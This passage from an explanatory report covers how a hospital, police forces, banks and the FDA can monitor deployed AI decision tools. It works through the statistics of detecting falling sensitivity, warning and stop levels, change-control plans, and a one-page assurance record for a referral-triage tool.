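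With such a tolerance in place, the NPCC could not have presented the reversal as a technical adjustment. It would have had to keep a cut-off within the limits, stop the searches, or change the limits and have a named person give the reason. That might well have changed the decision, since the case for the lower cut-off rested on a count of leads that nobody had sorted into right and wrong.

However, the same police chiefs would have controlled the tolerance, and forces that wanted more leads could have lobbied to relax it. Requiring police to report any breach to the regulator would probably have mattered more than the exact number, because the regulator would have known in 2024. The planned watchdog could fill this role if the code sets a figure for it to enforce.

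The NPCC could also have measured how many more offenders the higher cut-off missed. It could have taken several hundred solved cases in which the offender's photograph was in the database, run the original CCTV pictures at both cut-offs, and counted how often each returned the offender and how often it returned only strangers. The forces already had the pictures and knew who the offenders were, so the test would probably have taken only weeks, and they could have kept the higher cut-off in the meantime.

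## Keeping thresholds valid after deployment

The referral tool's 90% sensitivity was measured with one version of the software, last year's letters and the nurses on duty at the time. The software, letters and staff can all change after launch, often without anyone at the hospital deciding to change them. The hospital needs a way to notice when the tool no longer meets its thresholds, and someone who can act when that happens.

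### Why a passing result goes out of date

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on measuring how AI medical devices perform in use, lists the usual causes of shifts in performance: changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, infrastructure, user behaviour, workflow and clinical guidelines.

Suppose family doctors start referring patients earlier under a new guideline. If referrals double to 20,000 a year and the extra patients are all healthy, the tool will flag about 80 letters a week, far more than the clinic's 45 urgent appointments. Sick patients will wait longer even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Sensitivity may fall too, because patients at an earlier stage have milder symptoms and their letters contain less information that the software can use.

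Updates can also change a tool's performance. A supplier can retrain its model and improve average results across its customers while worsening results at one hospital. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company may change the model without telling the supplier.

Staff also adapt. Nurses who see eleven false alarms for every correct flag may start to dismiss flags more quickly. If they dismissed 20% of correct flags instead of 10%, the whole system would find about 145 of the 200 sick patients instead of 162. That is 72%, below the hospital's 75% minimum.

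New uses are the easiest change to overlook because the software stays the same. If the emergency department starts using the tool, for example, the original test provides almost no evidence about how it will perform there.

### How long it takes to notice a fall

The most direct check is to count how many sick patients the tool finds. If its sensitivity was *p*₀ at launch and has fallen to *p*₁, the number of sick patients needed to detect the fall is roughly:

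*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* is about 69. The hospital sees 200 sick patients a year, so it would take 18 weeks to see 69, during which the tool would miss about seven more patients than expected.

| Fall in sensitivity | Sick patients needed | Time for the whole hospital | Time for group B (40 a year) |
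|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | About 20 | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| 90% to 80% | About 69 | 18 weeks | 21 months |
| 90% to 85% | About 250 | 15 months | Over 6 years |

These times assume that the hospital learns of every miss, which is optimistic because some missed patients are diagnosed months later or at another hospital. Suppose the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 80% and the hospital learns of only half the misses. Of 69 sick patients, the tool finds 55 and misses 14, and the hospital knows about 7 of those 14. The apparent sensitivity is then 55 out of 62, or 89%, which hides almost all of the fall.

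Recent months will always look too good because flagged patients are diagnosed sooner than missed ones. The hospital could wait six months before counting each batch of referrals, but it would then take about ten months to detect the fall in performance.

A dozen similar hospitals that pooled their data would together see 69 sick patients in about ten days. They would quickly notice a bad software update that affected all of them, but not a broken scanner at one hospital.

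### Faster signals and what they miss

While it waits for diagnoses, the hospital can watch things it can count every week.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unreadable letters | A faulty scanner or a new letter template | Letters the software accepts but misinterprets |
| Number of flags | More false alarms, or a surge in referrals | A fall in sensitivity |
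| A monthly retest on 300 old letters with known diagnoses | A change in the software or its cut-off | A change in the letters or the patients |
| Letters with known diagnoses mixed into nurses' work | Nurses dismissing more correct flags | Patients the tool never flags |
| A specialist's reading of some unflagged letters | Missed patients | Most of them, because they are rare |

The number of flags is the easiest signal to monitor because the software already records it, but a steady number is no evidence that the tool still finds sick patients. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, weekly flags would only drop from 41.2 to 40.8, and chance alone moves the count by about six in a typical week. A fall in specificity is easier to detect. If specificity fell from 80% to 75%, weekly flags would rise from 41 to about 51, and the hospital would probably notice within three weeks.

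Reading unflagged letters can reveal missed patients but takes a lot of work. At launch, about one unflagged patient in 393 has the disease, so a specialist who read 100 of these letters a week would find a missed patient about once a month. Reading only letters that scored just below the cut-off would probably find more, but would overlook patients whose letters scored far too low.

Signals about input data deserve more attention than they usually get, because Kopanitsa linked declining performance more to missing and delayed data than to changes in the patients.

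### Warning levels and stop levels

A warning level is a result at which someone must investigate while the tool stays in use. A stop level is a result at which staff stop relying on the tool until it passes a new test. If the hospital has only a stop level, staff will be reluctant to set it close to normal performance, because every false alarm would disrupt the clinic. If it has only a warning level, an investigation can go on for months while patients wait.

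The hospital could review each block of 69 sick patients, with 12 misses as its warning level and 16 as its stop level.

| True sensitivity | Chance of a warning (12 or more misses) | Chance of a stop (16 or more misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 75% | 30% |
| 70% | 99% | 92% |

If the tool's performance drops to 80%, the chance of a warning is 75%, slightly below the intended 80%, because the formula is approximate and the number of misses must be a whole number. With about three blocks a year, a tool that hasn't changed would cause a false warning about once in nine years. Reviewing the latest 69 patients every week would catch some drops in performance sooner but also cause more false warnings.

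The hospital should act on 16 misses in 69, even though they don't prove that the tool has become unacceptable. If one miss counts as 100 false alarms and specificity is still 80%, the tool does more harm than hand-sorting once its sensitivity drops below about 82%. The observed sensitivity is 77%, and having the nurses sort by hand is a reasonable alternative while someone finds out what is wrong.

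A tool at 80% would reach the stop level in only three blocks out of ten, so the hospital should also treat a warning as a stop if nobody can explain it within four weeks. Whatever the counts, the hospital should stop the tool immediately if it discovers problems such as the tool running an untested version or filing unreadable letters as routine.

After a warning, the lead nurse should have the authority to get data from the supplier and assign staff to read extra letters. The nurse in charge on any shift should be able to stop the tool without asking permission, but restarting it should require the medical director's approval and a passing test. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a mistaken stop takes up some staff time, while a mistaken restart can harm patients. The police chiefs who raised the face-matching cut-off faced no such restriction on lowering it again, and did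 so within a month.

In the United States, Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a healthcare safety non-profit, gave buyers similar advice in November 2026. He urged them to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

Authority to stop using the tool is of little use without a fallback. The nurses would have to sort about 190 letters a week by hand, which they can't do if the hospital has moved them to other work or if new staff have never learned how. The hospital could check whether the nurses can still cope by switching the tool off for one planned day every few months.

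### The 2026 guidance for American banks

Banks have managed similar problems for longer than most hospitals, because they use statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve announced the change in a letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and published the new text as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

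Under the new text, banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened. If errors persistently fall outside "established performance thresholds", which the bank sets itself, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The same principles apply to models the bank buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code. When a bank extends a model to a new use, sound practice includes analysing that use further and reviewing the existing controls. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

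The most useful idea for a hospital is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing and influence to get something changed. Many organisations have someone who meets the first two conditions, but a data analyst who notices falling sensitivity and whose emails the medical director ignores does not meet the third.

The guidance is weaker as a requirement. The regulators expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also exclude generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must still decide how to control these systems, which are the hardest to monitor, with little help from the guidance.

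Like the hospital, banks have missing cases. A bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so comparing predictions with outcomes helps the bank find wrong approvals much more than wrong refusals.

### Which changes need a new assessment

A sensible rule is to retest whatever a change could affect. Retesting everything after every change would be expensive and would discourage suppliers from fixing faults.

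| Change | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake on the help page | Records it |
| The supplier retrains the model | Repeats the launch test on new letters, with the same pass marks |
| The supplier moves the cut-off | Repeats the launch test and recalculates the clinic's workload |
| The hospital replaces its booking software | Tests the route from flag to appointment |
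| Five more family practices join | Checks their letters against the operating conditions and counts their results separately |
| The emergency department wants to use the tool | Treats it as a new system, with its own harms, thresholds and test |

The hospital should agree these categories with the supplier in advance, since a supplier with an update ready to ship has an incentive to call it minor.

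The FDA has a formal version of this arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. Once the FDA authorises the device and plan together, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

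- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The protocol should also cover what triggers retraining, how the manufacturer will tell users about performance changes, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance has the same three parts.

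One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the referral tool. The software examines chest X-rays and moves patients with a possibly misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for higher sensitivity and extend it to new X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to teach the software to detect a collapsed lung, which it does with the same sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer must still submit a new application to the FDA because the plan didn't cover that use.

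In another example, software recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes a change that is in its plan but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers. This also requires a new application, because the same numerical threshold means something different when the right answers are established differently.

The FDA also recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose the hospital allowed each update to lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version. Five updates could then reduce the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the original would prevent this.

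The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action. The plan's main limit for a hospital is that a manufacturer can follow it exactly, using data from other sites, and still release an update that performs badly on that hospital's letters. The hospital should therefore require advance notice of updates in its contract and run its own test before installing them.

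### What the FDA has yet to settle

The FDA has developed its approach to planned changes much further than its approach to gradual decline in performance. In its 2025 request for comment, it observed that companies mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, how organisations define and respond to worsening performance, and how they balance expert review with automated monitoring. The request, which closed on 1 December 2025, was not guidance and proposed no thresholds.

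The work has since spread, but no settled method has emerged. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). It drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life dates from January 2025 and is still not final. Finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

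On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. It has been looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices after deployment. Together, these hospitals could detect problems considerably sooner if they count missed cases in the same way.

### A framework that turns measurements into decisions

Monitoring often ends with a dashboard that nobody has to act on. Alsayed tries to fix this in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (May 2026) by linking measurements to five states: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked. Each state has a corresponding action, from ordinary monitoring to suspension.

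A score between 0 and 1 helps people decide which state applies:

score = *a*(1 − disagreement) + *b*(1 − false-alarm gap) + *c*(1 − miss gap) + *d*(1 − instability)

"Disagreement" is how much fairness measures conflict when applied to the same system. The two gaps are differences in error rates between groups. "Instability" is how quickly the disagreement changes as the decision cut-off moves. The four weights add up to 1.

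Alsayed used FairFace, a public set of face photographs, to compare a face-recognition model with two retrained versions of it. One version was retrained with the groups balanced in each batch of photographs, and the other with focal loss, which puts more weight on difficult photographs.

| Version | Average miss rate | Gap in miss rates between groups | Disagreement | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
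| Original | 43% | 69 points | 0.68 | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced batches | 40% | 42 points | 0.41 | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 51% | 70 points | 0.62 | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

These results count against the score. The focal-loss version is less accurate than the original, with more misses, more false alarms and no smaller gap between groups, yet it gets a higher score and a milder state. Its score rises largely because the fairness measures disagree less, which can also happen when they all give bad results. The best version has a 42-point gap in miss rates, compared with the hospital's tolerance of five points, but could stay in use with restrictions.

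The paper doesn't give the weights or the cut-off scores that separate the states, and no single set of weights can produce all three reported scores. The rise from 0.48 to 0.71 would require at least 69% of the weight on disagreement and the miss gap, but then the original model could score no more than about 0.41. If the weights differed between versions, the scores aren't comparable.

Nobody has tested the framework on a live system either, and the paper discusses healthcare but does not test the framework there. Naming states in advance and attaching an action to each is still a good idea. A hospital can do this without the score by giving each harm its own warning and stop levels.

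### A one-page assurance record

The hospital's decisions are now spread across contracts, test reports and minutes, and a nurse who sees something odd won't read all of them. A one-page record should hold what she needs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that suppliers, users and outside firms can all carry out assurance, but the hospital should own the record because it describes the hospital's own use of the tool. The example below uses invented details.

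| Entry | Referral tool |
|---|---|
| Use | Flags letters about patients who may have the disease, so that a nurse can offer an urgent appointment. Staff must never reject a referral because it has no flag |
| Version | 3.1, at the cut-off the hospital tested, in use from 4 January |
| Conditions | Typed, readable letters in English about adults; outpatient clinics only; up to 60 letters a day; two trained nurses every weekday; 45 urgent appointments a week |
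| Thresholds and reasons | Sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 75%, which does no more harm than hand-sorting if one miss counts as 100 false alarms. At least 85% in each language group and a gap of at most five points, because two extra missed patients a year in group B is the most the hospital can defend. At least 75% of sick patients seen within 14 days, so that no more than 50 a year wait longer |
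| Results | Sensitivity 90% (180 of 200, lower 95% bound 86%). Specificity 80%, give or take one point. Group A 92.5%. Group B 80% (32 of 40, interval 65% to 90%), which fails. A nurse now reads unflagged letters that don't describe symptoms, which raised group B to 90% in a trial (36 of 40, interval 77% to 96%) |
| Untested | The share of sick patients seen within 14 days, which the hospital has only calculated, at 81%. Whether the language gap is really within five points, because group B is too small. Patients diagnosed at other hospitals |
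| Warning | 12 misses in a block of 69 sick patients, more than 8% of letters unreadable in a month, or weekly flags outside 29 to 53 twice in a row. The lead nurse investigates within four weeks |
| Stop | 16 misses in a block of 69, an unexplained warning after four weeks, or an untested version in use. Nurses sort every letter by hand |
| New assessment | Any new model, cut-off, clinic or purpose, and in any case by 4 January next year |
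| Owner | The medical director, by name. Any nurse in charge can stop the tool, but only the medical director can restart it |

The "untested" entry is the most important one for new staff to see, though it is also the one a supplier would most like to remove. The hospital can also use it as a list of what to measure in the first year, starting with how many sick patients get an early appointment.

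Whenever the hospital changes a threshold, it should leave the old figure on the page with the date and the reason. Otherwise, someone could lower the minimum sensitivity to 80% after a bad quarter, and a later reader would think the tool had always passed.
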